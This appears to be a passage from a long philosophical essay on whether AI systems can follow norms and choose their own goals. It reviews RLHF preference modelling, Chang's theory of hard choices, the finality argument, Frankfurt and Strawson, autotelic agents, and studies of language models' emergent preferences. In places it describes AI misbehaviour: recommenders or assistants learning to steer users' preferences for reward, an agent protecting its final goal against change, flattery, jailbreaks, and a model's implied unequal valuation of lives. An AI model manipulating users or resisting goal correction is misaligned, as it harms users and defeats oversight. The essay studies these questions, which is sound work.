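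The boundary between Class II and Class III is harder to draw. The adaptive memristor's resistance changes, and so do the settings that control its adjustment, but the equations governing all of them stay the same. If an observer counts T as part of the system's memory, "apply T, then update it with G" is a fixed rule, and the system belongs in Class II. A language-model agent with fixed weights can be classified either way, depending on whether its saved notes count as memory or as part of its rule. Classifying a system therefore requires the kind of choice that Abel and colleagues describe. The shift in the memristor's loop does not depend on that choice, however, and anyone who records the same voltage and current for long enough will find it.

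## Satisfying preferences, and choosing where they give no answer

A language-model agent gets its norms from its users and developers. Developers supply many of them through RLHF, in which people compare two answers to the same request and a reward model learns from these comparisons how to score answers.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With β set to 1 and two answers that score rA and rB,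 this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same result as 3 and 2.

Training reverses this calculation, finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A over B, those scores differ by about 1. The difference is the same whether all 100 slightly preferred A and 27 chose B by mistake, or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B.

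Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The best-fitting scores predict the right number of wins for each answer. Each answer appeared in six comparisons and won three, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A large group of indifferent people tossing coins would produce much the same scores. The objective no longer reflects the raters' disagreement, and something irrelevant, such as a slight bonus for longer answers, could decide which answer the language model learns to give.

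### Missing, mixed and changing preferences

A single person can also lack a preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding the two equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

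Choices don't reveal the gap either. If a viewer picks a comedy over a war documentary, the recommender records a preference for the comedy. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a choice like this has at least three possible explanations. The viewer may have preferred the comedy all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over.

Even a clear preference may conflict with what someone values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preference data mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. A viewer who stays up until two in the morning to watch another episode produces the same data whether they love the series or wish they could stop. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, but the data don't show which conditions to exclude, so somebody has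 to decide using a standard from outside the data.

A recommender can also change the preferences it serves. Suppose a viewer gives both thrillers and documentaries an average rating of 4. After a year of only thrillers, the viewer rates thrillers 4.6 and documentaries 2.5. The year looks like a success by the later ratings, but by the original ones it was no better than a mixture of the two genres, and the viewer now enjoys documentaries less. The goal of satisfying the viewer's preferences leaves open whether the original or the later preferences should count.

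The basic film recommender has no incentive to cause this change, because its training only rewards accurate predictions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total ratings over the year could learn to cause it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same incentive in an assistant whose reward depends on its current instructions. If it adds up rewards across all its instructions, it earns more by persuading the user to ask for easier things.

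As a remedy, they suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would rank outcomes under any given schedule of instructions but have no preference between schedules, and so no reason to influence what the user asks for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Gaps in people's preferences make those preferences hard to learn, but similar gaps might make a machine safer.

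Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Wang replies that the standards can conflict too. A good assistant should be honest and kind, and its role may not settle how to weigh honesty against kindness. Wang also accuses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of treating missing preferences as a limit on people's rationality. That seems unfair, since they argue at length that a rational agent needn't have complete preferences.

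Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, later extended the criticism to values written as plain text, such as the principles in an AI company's constitution for its models. They think such text has too little structure for reliable reasoning in new situations, and they propose "thick models of value" that also represent why people value something. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical. A recommender's model of this kind might record that a viewer values documentaries for what they teach and comedies for the chance to laugh with a friend. On a night when both matter, the model could still fail to settle which to show.

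### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a theory of such cases. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she considers someone choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie purely by taste. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, the pie is sweet and comforting, and neither tastes better to this person. To check whether they taste equally good, the person adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, the improved pie would have to be better than the sorbet. But the person may still find that neither is better. In that case, the plain pie was not better than the sorbet, worse, or equally good.

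This is known as the small-improvement argument, and it creates a problem for reward models. Suppose a hundred diners share these judgements, and choose either dessert equally often when neither is better. Suppose also that 95 of them choose pie with cream over plain pie, and the other five slip. A reward model that gives each dessert a single score would fit their choices like this:

| Comparison | Diners choosing the first | Reward model's prediction |
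|---|---|---|
| Pie with cream or plain pie | 95% | 79% |
| Pie with cream or sorbet | 50% | 66% |
| Sorbet or plain pie | 50% | 66% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for the pie with cream, 0 for the sorbet and −0.66 for the plain pie. The reward model therefore ranks the sorbet between the two pies, although none of the diners does. It also underestimates how much they like the cream.

One reply to Chang is that the diner has a preference but doesn't know it. Chang answers that people have authority over what tastes better to them, and that if the improvement was too small to notice, the diner can add a second dollop. Another reply, that the desserts can't be compared at all, is wrong because a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation that holds between options that differ in kind but are in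 the same neighbourhood of value.

Other philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness in words like "better", an explanation Chang rejects. The small-improvement argument shows that treating the options as equal is a mistake, but it doesn't settle this dispute. The dispute matters for machines because Chang's *Human in the Loop!* allows a machine to toss a coin between options that are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but never between options on a par.

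### Coins, defaults and commitments

Chang thinks people can do better than toss a coin when their reasons don't favour either option. Someone facing such a choice between careers in law and philosophy can, for example, commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. On Chang's view, this commitment gives the excitement new force as a reason, which may make philosophy the better choice for that person. Such commitments help make people who they are. They are also limited by the reasons people already have, so nobody can create a good reason for murder by committing to it.

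People can also drift into an option because it is easiest or will please their parents. In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls drifting rational but tossing a coin irrational, which is puzzling because neither involves commitment. She also says choosing a toaster can be a hard choice, yet tossing a coin between two toasters hardly seems irrational. Chang could reply that her prohibition on tossing a coin concerns only how the options relate to each other, and that saving time is a separate reason to toss one. But that reason also applies to a self-driving car with half a second to choose between two routes.

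Chang's criticism of AI has been fairly consistent. In a column for the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI assumes either that one option is better than the other or that both are equally good. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang argued in February 2025 that a machine may predict how a person would commit, but that its values will diverge from the person's if the person never actually does so. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares relying on AI for hard choices to letting well-meaning parents choose one's career and spouse. The choices may be perfectly good, but the person becomes someone else's version of themselves.

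Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She told Cherwell that this would require a fundamental change to AI models. Wang agrees that current AI agents can't identify such choices, but suggests a more modest solution. An agent would have several reward models with slightly different weights, and would identify a choice as hard when they disagree.

Suppose the choice is between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 for cost and 8 for architecture. One reward model gives cost 60 per cent of the weight, and the other gives it 40 per cent.

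| | Cost 60%, architecture 40% | Cost 40%, architecture 60% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6.2 | 6.8 | |
| Lisbon | 6.8 | 6.2 | Hard choice |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (8.5 for cost) | 7.1 | 6.4 | Still a hard choice |
| Lisbon, much cheaper (10 for cost) | 8.0 | 7.0 | Lisbon |

This arrangement passes the small-improvement test even though each reward model always gives a ranking, which is evidence that a system built from optimisers can recognise a hard choice. Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a slightly wider range would make the system count more choices as hard. A language-model agent might not need the extra reward models, since it could ask the traveller whether a slightly cheaper flight to Lisbon would decide the choice. Wang doubts that a language model could reliably learn to label hard choices from human data, because few people distinguish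 a hard choice from uncertainty or indifference. Asking about a small improvement avoids some of that difficulty.

Recognising a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Wang defines resolving it as using deliberation to form a preference where there was none. Suppose the traveller tosses a coin, gets Lisbon, and then sees a small discount on Barcelona. The toss hasn't made them prefer Lisbon, so they could just as well toss again. If they had committed to a holiday by the sea in Lisbon, they would probably ignore the discount.

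A learned default is harder to distinguish from commitment. A travel agent program whose training biased it towards Lisbon would also ignore the discount. But the bias existed before the traveller asked, and the program would apply it to every traveller with similar tastes. Chang's comparison with parents is most convincing here, because the default may send a million people on holidays they enjoy while taking away a chance for them to decide what they wanted.

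An agent could also form a preference while choosing. It might write in its notes that this trip is about architecture, then choose the hotel and tours to fit. That is closer to commitment than a default is, but Chang denies that commitments are just plans or policies, and says machines can never make them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that robots can't use reasons created by commitment to break ties. Wang claims, more cautiously, that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. Some systems do modify their own rewards, but through a process that people design.

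Even if an AI agent could commit, people might not want it to. When the choice is about someone's career, the agent's commitment would not substitute for that person's own. When nobody has time to decide, as in driving, Wang thinks there may be a case for letting the agent resolve the choice itself. A random pick breaks the link between the agent's internal states and its actions, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. But Wang admits that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable. Wang also admits that letting agents adjust their objectives could make them more dangerous.

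### Whether an optimiser can follow norms

Some options should be ruled out however attractive they are. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained with RLHF can't rule anything out in this way. In Sarma's view, a system that follows norms must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. RLHF combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so any of them can be traded for enough of the others. The system also never really stops, because it always produces the highest-scoring output, even when that output is a refusal.

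Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument and can't be an agent, however capable it becomes. This conclusion depends on the claim that maximising an objective determines every step the system takes, but a deployed language model doesn't normally work this way. Training uses rewards to adjust the model's weights, but the deployed model doesn't compute a reward. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Even if the procedure always picks the most probable token, it is maximising probability at each step rather than reward.

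Sarma makes a similar distinction in defence of people. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive fitness, but people don't calculate their fitness before they act. Sarma calls them "adaptation-executors" and says that evolution could therefore give them the ability to override their own rewards. By the same reasoning, RLHF could produce a model that carries out learned dispositions without maximising reward, and one of those dispositions might be to stop. Whether a model has such a mechanism depends on its internal workings and can't be determined from the mathematics of its training.

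Some AI systems do maximise a score while they run. A chess engine does, and so does a chatbot that drafts ten answers and uses a reward model to pick one. But they can have absolute boundaries too. A chess engine considers only legal moves, so no score would persuade it to move a bishop like a knight. In general, a designer can define a set of permitted actions and have the system choose the best of them:

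choose the a in P(s) with the highest r(a)

P(s) is the set of actions permitted in situation s, and r(a) is the score of action a. If P(s) always includes stopping, the system can stop whenever every other action is forbidden.

Designers can also rank outcomes lexicographically. The system compares two outcomes on safety first, and considers helpfulness only if they are equally safe, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Sarma objects that such systems stop improving the first value at some threshold and start on the second, and that this shows the first is tradeable. That is true of systems with a "safe enough" threshold, but a strict lexicographic ranking doesn't have one.

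A system that maximises a single score can still sometimes respect a boundary. If accuracy earns 100 points and user satisfaction can never add more than 10, the system cannot raise its score by sacrificing accuracy for satisfaction. Sarma uses these two rewards and says the system will sacrifice accuracy whenever it can gain 101 units of satisfaction, but this requires satisfaction to contribute more than 10. The protection is weaker when the outcome is uncertain. A 1 per cent chance of losing the 100 points lowers the expected score by only one point, so the system would accept that risk for a certain gain of two. People also accept small risks of doing something wrong, though usually not because they have calculated how large a gain would justify the risk.

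Sarma dismisses filters and other hard constraints as external management, arguing that a system that follows norms understands why something is wrong and doesn't just avoid items on a list. The distinction is reasonable, but it is no longer a mathematical objection to optimisation. It also conflicts with another requirement, that the alarm for stopping the system must work without inference, as pain does when someone touches a hot stove. Sarma holds that norms depend on context in ways no finite list can capture, and applying such norms can take a good deal of inference, as when recognising that a legal claim lacks evidence.

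The practical evidence is mixed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, after it assured them the cases were real. Sarma treats such failures, along with flattery and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), as necessary results of optimisation. But Sarma says that people who flatter or invent things have violated norms they were able to follow. The failures alone can't justify treating models and people differently.

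Sarma is right that a trained refusal isn't a prohibition. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.99 per cent of the time will comply with about a hundred in a million such requests. Developers who need a guarantee have to remove the action from the model's available options, as a chess engine's rules exclude illegal moves, rather than rely on penalising it in training.

### Letting reasons limit the options

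In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a reinforcement learner that works in this way. In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

The agent has two rules, to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, and a separate ranking puts rescue first. When someone is drowning and another person blocks the way to them, the agent can't follow both rules, so the rescue rule overrides the other. A "shield" then removes every action that doesn't fit the remaining obligation, and the reinforcement learner chooses among the rest. A bigger reward for fast delivery wouldn't bring the removed actions back.

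The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", who could be a person. When the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. The agent can apply that reason whenever the same fact is present, whereas a lower reward would only signal that something had gone wrong. However, someone must first label the morally relevant facts and work out which movements count as waiting or rescuing. Baum and colleagues left testing to future work.

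If neither rule outranks the other, several sets of obligations may remain, and the agent picks one at random. Chang would object to a random choice if saving the person in the water and protecting the person on the bridge were on a par. But the agent can't wait for someone to make a commitment while a person drowns, and choosing at random at least keeps it from doing something that neither rule supports.

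Sarma considers a later design called GRACE, which also separates moral reasoning from optimisation, and says the separation confirms that the optimiser can't follow norms by itself. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the whole system can. A person can follow norms even though their desire for cake can't do so by itself.

### Responsibility for actions shaped by reward

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that an agent with a reward function can't be truly morally responsible for harming someone, meaning that it wouldn't be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Sripada's example is an agent whose reward function values cheese above grapes. If it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. Learning won't change this, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Likewise,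 an agent whose reward function values cruelty above kindness can't knowingly choose kindness.

Making the agent more complex doesn't help, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. Letting it learn a new reward function doesn't help either, because it would need a higher-level reward function to choose between the candidates. An agent could have the goal of doing whatever morality requires and work out the details by reasoning, but the same reasoning wouldn't motivate an agent that started with the goal of serving its own interests.

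Sripada also considers an analogy with beliefs. People who start with different beliefs can converge as they see more evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards could converge on good aims. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to what a reinforcement learner learns about its actions. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard by which evidence improves beliefs, and learning doesn't change that standard.

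Sripada presents this as an improvement on older arguments against moral responsibility because it doesn't rely on determinism, or on the principle that people are responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires behind them. It does seem to avoid relying on determinism, but it's less clear that it avoids relying on the principle. The objection to learning a new reward function is that the agent didn't choose the higher-level one, which is very close to that principle. Someone who thinks a cruel person can be to blame for cruelty they didn't choose has little reason to excuse the cruel machine on these grounds alone.

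The argument also assumes that a trained agent's aim is the one its reward function specifies. The CoinRun player had earned rewards for getting coins, but it ran past a coin to reach the end of the level. By Sripada's definition it made a mistake, since it failed to get the reward. But if its aim had become to reach the end, it succeeded. Likewise, a deployed language-model agent with fixed weights may not aim at what its reward model rewarded. An unchangeable reward function therefore can't be the whole explanation of why the agent isn't responsible.

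Sripada argues that the conclusion also applies to people if their brains work by reinforcement learning, which Sripada regards as an open empirical question. People can form new attachments, for example to a football team, but on this account innate rewards such as companionship guide which attachments they form. If people do work this way, the argument gives no more reason to blame a developer who wrote a harmful reward function than to blame the machine that learned from it.

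## Choosing one's own goals

Sripada's reinforcement learner can learn almost anything except a different reward function. People seem able to change even their most basic goals. Someone who has given twenty years to a political party may leave it to raise children, and may also conclude that the party never deserved those years. The strongest criterion for agency requires full autonomy of goals, meaning that an agent can assess and replace even the goals by which it has judged everything else.

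### Deutsch's argument from chess

David Deutsch defends this criterion in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), starting with chess engines. Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and the engine's task is to find one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely. Deutsch says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to the branches likely to lead to that goal. This is slightly too strong, since faster computers also helped by letting engines search more branches, but none of the improvements changed the goal.

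Deutsch describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a program that can create new explanations as people do. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to win, decide halfway through a game to go for the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. A chess engine can't have these ideas, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

Deutsch's next premise is that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves during the search. For example, someone trying to make a better candle may start to wonder what light is and decide, without applying any fixed measure, that this question is more important.

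If that is right, nobody can specify in advance what will count as success for a thinker, or prove that it will never have a particular thought. But developers usually train a program by defining an objective they can test and rewarding progress towards it. Deutsch therefore expects that they will have to drop this method to create an AGI, a task he compares to raising a child.

Deutsch imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. Pupils might get extra credit for not turning up, but a pupil who stays away to earn the credit is doing what the school wants. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb disobeys the user but does what its developers trained it to do. If they also trained it to defy them, it would still be doing what they trained it to do when it defied them.

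The paradox rules out disobedience as a training target, but it is less of a problem for someone who only observes the program. An observer who had never rewarded it for switching problems could still notice that it had abandoned a chess problem for a more interesting one. Deutsch allows for something like this, since he shares Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one.

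The argument is weakest where it moves from what a thinker does to how people must make one. Natural selection also works by a fixed criterion, yet it produced people, who can revise their objectives and even take vows of celibacy. Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual environment. He objects that this would cause vast suffering, but doesn't claim that it would fail. So the argument gives good reason to think that developers couldn't write down a thinker's objectives in advance, but weaker reason to think that training towards some other objective could never produce a thinker.

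### Why a rational agent might keep its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a rational agent will protect its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake. They reason that the agent judges every action, including changing its final goal, by the final goal it has now. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the "finality argument" and rejects it.

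Suppose an agent's final goal is to make paper clips, and it expects to make a million of them. If it adopted the goal of making staples instead, it would make a million staples and no paper clips, and would be perfectly satisfied with that result. But it judges the switch by its current goal, which gives staples no value, so it compares a million paper clips with none and keeps its goal.

This conclusion supports Bostrom's worry that a very capable system might go on making paper clips until it had used up the world. It also gives reason for hope, because a system that started with the goal of serving humanity would pursue that goal just as persistently.

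The obvious objection is that people do change their final goals. Defenders of the argument reply that these people never had a single final goal. Evolution and society gave them a jumble of instincts and influences, and different ones dominate at different times. In the defenders' view, the party member always cared about both politics and family but the balance shifted, and better-designed agents wouldn't have this flaw.

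Totschnig grants that this may explain some cases, but he rejects the premise that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an agent that learns more will get better at pursuing its goal without coming to doubt it. Deutsch has to reject this premise too, since he thinks objectives are open to the same criticism as other ideas.

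Totschnig argues that what a goal means depends on what the agent believes. If an agent has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip. A technical definition based on alloys and sizes helps, but it relies on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone with old instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, would now have to decide what the instructions meant, if anything.

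A machine that can reinterpret its goal is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control it by writing that goal down. Totschnig says that for practical purposes such reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy. That seems too strong, because interpreting a goal is different from replacing it. A judge who works out how an old postal law applies to email may reach a surprising result, but is still trying to apply the law.

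Totschnig also argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that it considered valid. Totschnig believes this argument is incontrovertible, but an agent could understand that its goal lacks support without caring. An AI that makes paper clips might be able to explain why they have no ultimate value and still keep making them. To rule this out, Totschnig would have to show that a belief about what is valuable motivates every agent that holds it, and philosophers still dispute whether it motivates every person.

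In 2020 Totschnig explained that existing machines never questioned their goals because each one's knowledge was limited to a single domain, such as road traffic for a self-driving car. That explanation doesn't cover today's language models, which can discuss at length where values come from. They are therefore a good place to look for machines starting to question their goals, as he predicts.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, finds another gap in the finality argument, which shows at most that an agent won't take an action it believes will change its goal. Since no agent has a perfect model of the world, it might change its goal by mistake. An agent with limited time may also settle for an action that is good enough, without working out which is best. These points make goal changes more likely, but an agent that loses its goal by accident hasn't chosen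 a new one.

Dennis also considers an agent with a hierarchy of goals, with making paper clips near the bottom and serving humanity at the top. Once there are enough paper clips, the agent replaces that goal with one that serves humanity better. The top goal never changes, so Totschnig would presumably deny that the agent is fully autonomous. Dennis isn't sure. An agent that keeps taking up and dropping projects for the good of humanity would look autonomous to most people, and it is hard to see what the agent would gain from also being able to abandon the goal of serving humanity.

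### Desires about desires

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If they take the drug anyway, they act against the desire they identify with. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. A wanton may still be very good at working out how to get what it wants.

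The thermostat, the film recommender and the chess engine are wantons at most. Retraining changes the recommender's predictions, but the recommender has no attitude towards the aim of predicting ratings. A language-model agent is harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent is free to edit its file of standing instructions, one of which is to finish every job as fast as possible. After three users complain about bugs, the agent replaces that instruction with one to run all the tests first. It has assessed and rejected one of its aims, and it follows the new instruction in later jobs.

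Whether this meets Frankfurt's condition depends on why the agent made the edit. If another line in the file is "keep users satisfied", speed was only a means to that goal, and the agent has found a better one. An experimenter could check by changing that line to "keep costs low" and seeing whether the agent keeps the instruction about speed. If the agent's edits always serve whatever goal is in that line, the file is a written version of Dennis's hierarchy.

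A more convincing agent would sometimes doubt the top line of its file as well. It might notice that its most satisfied users were the ones it had flattered, and rewrite the line because it conflicted with honesty. On another job, it might qualify its rule about honesty because blunt remarks had hurt someone for no good reason. It could then criticise any line in the file, though it would always rely on some lines to criticise others.

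A well-known objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is just one more desire. The addict's wish to be free of the craving might come from a parent's disapproval, which the addict never chose to care about. If a third-order desire has to approve the second-order one, something else will have to approve the third.

### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson uses this kind of regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. He relies on the principle that Sripada hoped to do without, that people are responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires and values behind them. To be responsible for those values, people would have to have chosen them. But they would need a basis for that choice, such as a principle about which values are worth having. They would have to have chosen that principle too, on the basis of a further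 principle, and so on without end.

The former party member may say that family matters more than politics. If asked why, they may mention loyalty, which they learned from a grandmother they didn't choose. Similarly, the coding agent's reasons for editing its file lead back to other lines in the file and then to its training, which it also didn't choose.

Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if their choices have causes, reply that Strawson demands too much. In their view, people only need to be able to consider a goal, respond to reasons for and against it, and change it when there is good reason to. The party member did all this without creating their own character from nothing. The reply gives a sensible account of choosing a goal, whether or not it works as a theory of blame.

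Both arguments apply to machines on the same terms as to people. If a starting point supplied by something else rules out choosing one's goals, then people can't choose theirs, since genes and upbringing supplied their starting points. If it doesn't, the fact that a developer wrote a machine's first goals can't by itself show that the machine is unable to choose its own. A developer, unlike evolution, acts deliberately, but so do parents who raise a child in a religion, and the child may later reject the religion or come to hold it for reasons of their own.

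It is more useful to ask what a system can do with the goals it started with. In Dennis's hierarchy, a system can evaluate every other goal against the top goal, but has nothing against which to evaluate the top goal itself. People can apparently question any of their values in light of the rest, though not all of them at once. The jumble of human values, which defenders of the finality argument regard as a defect, may make this possible, because someone with several independent values can criticise one by appealing to the others rather than to an outside standard.

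### Machines that generate goals

Some reinforcement learners set their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Each goal consists of a description and a function that measures progress towards it. In a room with coloured blocks, the description might be "red block on the left-hand shelf", and the function would return 1 if the block is there and 0 if it isn't. The agent repeats the following steps:

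1. It observes the starting situation.
2. It samples a goal from a space of possible goals.
3. It acts, using a policy that takes both the situation and the goal into account.
4. It stores what happened in its memory.
5. It relabels past attempts with other goals. If it was aiming for the left-hand shelf but put the block on the right-hand one, the attempt becomes a successful example of the goal "right-hand shelf".
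6. It calculates its own rewards with the goals' scoring functions and uses them to improve its policy.
7. It updates its goal descriptions, its scoring functions and its rule for sampling goals.

Sampling goals at random would waste time on those that are too easy or impossible. Many autotelic agents therefore favour goals on which they are making progress. In one version, the value of practising a goal is:

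value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

Learning progress is the size of the recent change in the success rate. Suppose an agent's success at stacking blocks has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, its success at pushing them has risen from 0.7 to 0.9, and its success at juggling them is still 0. Each skill's value is its current failure rate multiplied by its learning progress, so stacking has a value of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, pushing has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and juggling has 0. The agent will mostly practise stacking. It will also return to a skill it is losing, because a fall in the success rate counts as much as a rise.

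In most of these systems, engineers define the goal space in advance, for example all the block positions within a robot's reach. Colas and colleagues accept that this falls short of an agent that builds its own repertoire of goals. Other agents learn the space from situations they have already been in, which limits them to variations on their experience. A program called IMAGINE avoids this limit by recombining language. After meeting the goals of growing a blue object and grasping a red one, it could set itself the goal of growing a red one. This made it explore more and perform better on unfamiliar goals.

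Later work has applied these ideas to language models. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that estimates its own learning progress to prioritise among many goals expressed in words. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool gave the small model Qwen3-4B tools for reading and writing files, and told it to invent a task whenever the user didn't supply one. The tasks it generated were to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising perfect numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models learn from. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same one again.

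*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models "free time" with web search and a command line. The more capable models used their tools more and covered more topics in a session. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and simulate patterns of cells, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

When the block-stacking agent picks a goal from a space that somebody designed, learning progress serves as its final goal. The agent makes a choice in one sense, since nobody told it to practise stacking. But it practises stacking only because it is improving at it, and it can't assess whether improvement is worth having.

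Whether a program counts as "autotelic", meaning that it chooses its own goals, also depends on where an observer draws the agent's boundary. Agent57, which plays video games, adjusts the balance between the game's own rewards and extra rewards for exploring. Colas and colleagues point out that it becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism that sets this balance as part of the agent.

Children's curiosity is built in too, so the criterion is whether an agent can reject such a drive. A fifteen-year-old who loves mastering new skills may decide to give up piano practice and spend the summer with a sick friend. The block-stacking agent chooses its goals, but it can't assess the basis for those choices because it can't represent the thought that stacking blocks is a waste of time.

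### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Developers may also create goals without meaning to. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the order of the options swapped, then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx²:

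P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the value in brackets into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1 and both variances are 0.5, that value is 1 and the probability is 0.84. The better this equation fits a language model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle like the one in Condorcet's paradox. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They also had some preferences that no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it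 might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For an endangered species, these might range from near-extinction to full recovery. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series passed this test.

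Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54.1 per cent. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, and the models' choices generally followed the quality of the outcome. The results are therefore compatible with real preferences, though less orderly ones than Mazeika and colleagues' figures suggest.

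Some of the inconsistency in models' choices follows a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking couldn't explain how often such cycles occurred. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a mixture can produce cycles, just as the combined rankings of Condorcet's three raters do.

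At least some of the rankings needed to describe these models' answers probably reflect different guesses rather than competing sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two cities had more people, which isn't a matter of values, and describing the answers of one model, OLMo 3 7B, still took the equivalent of almost five rankings.

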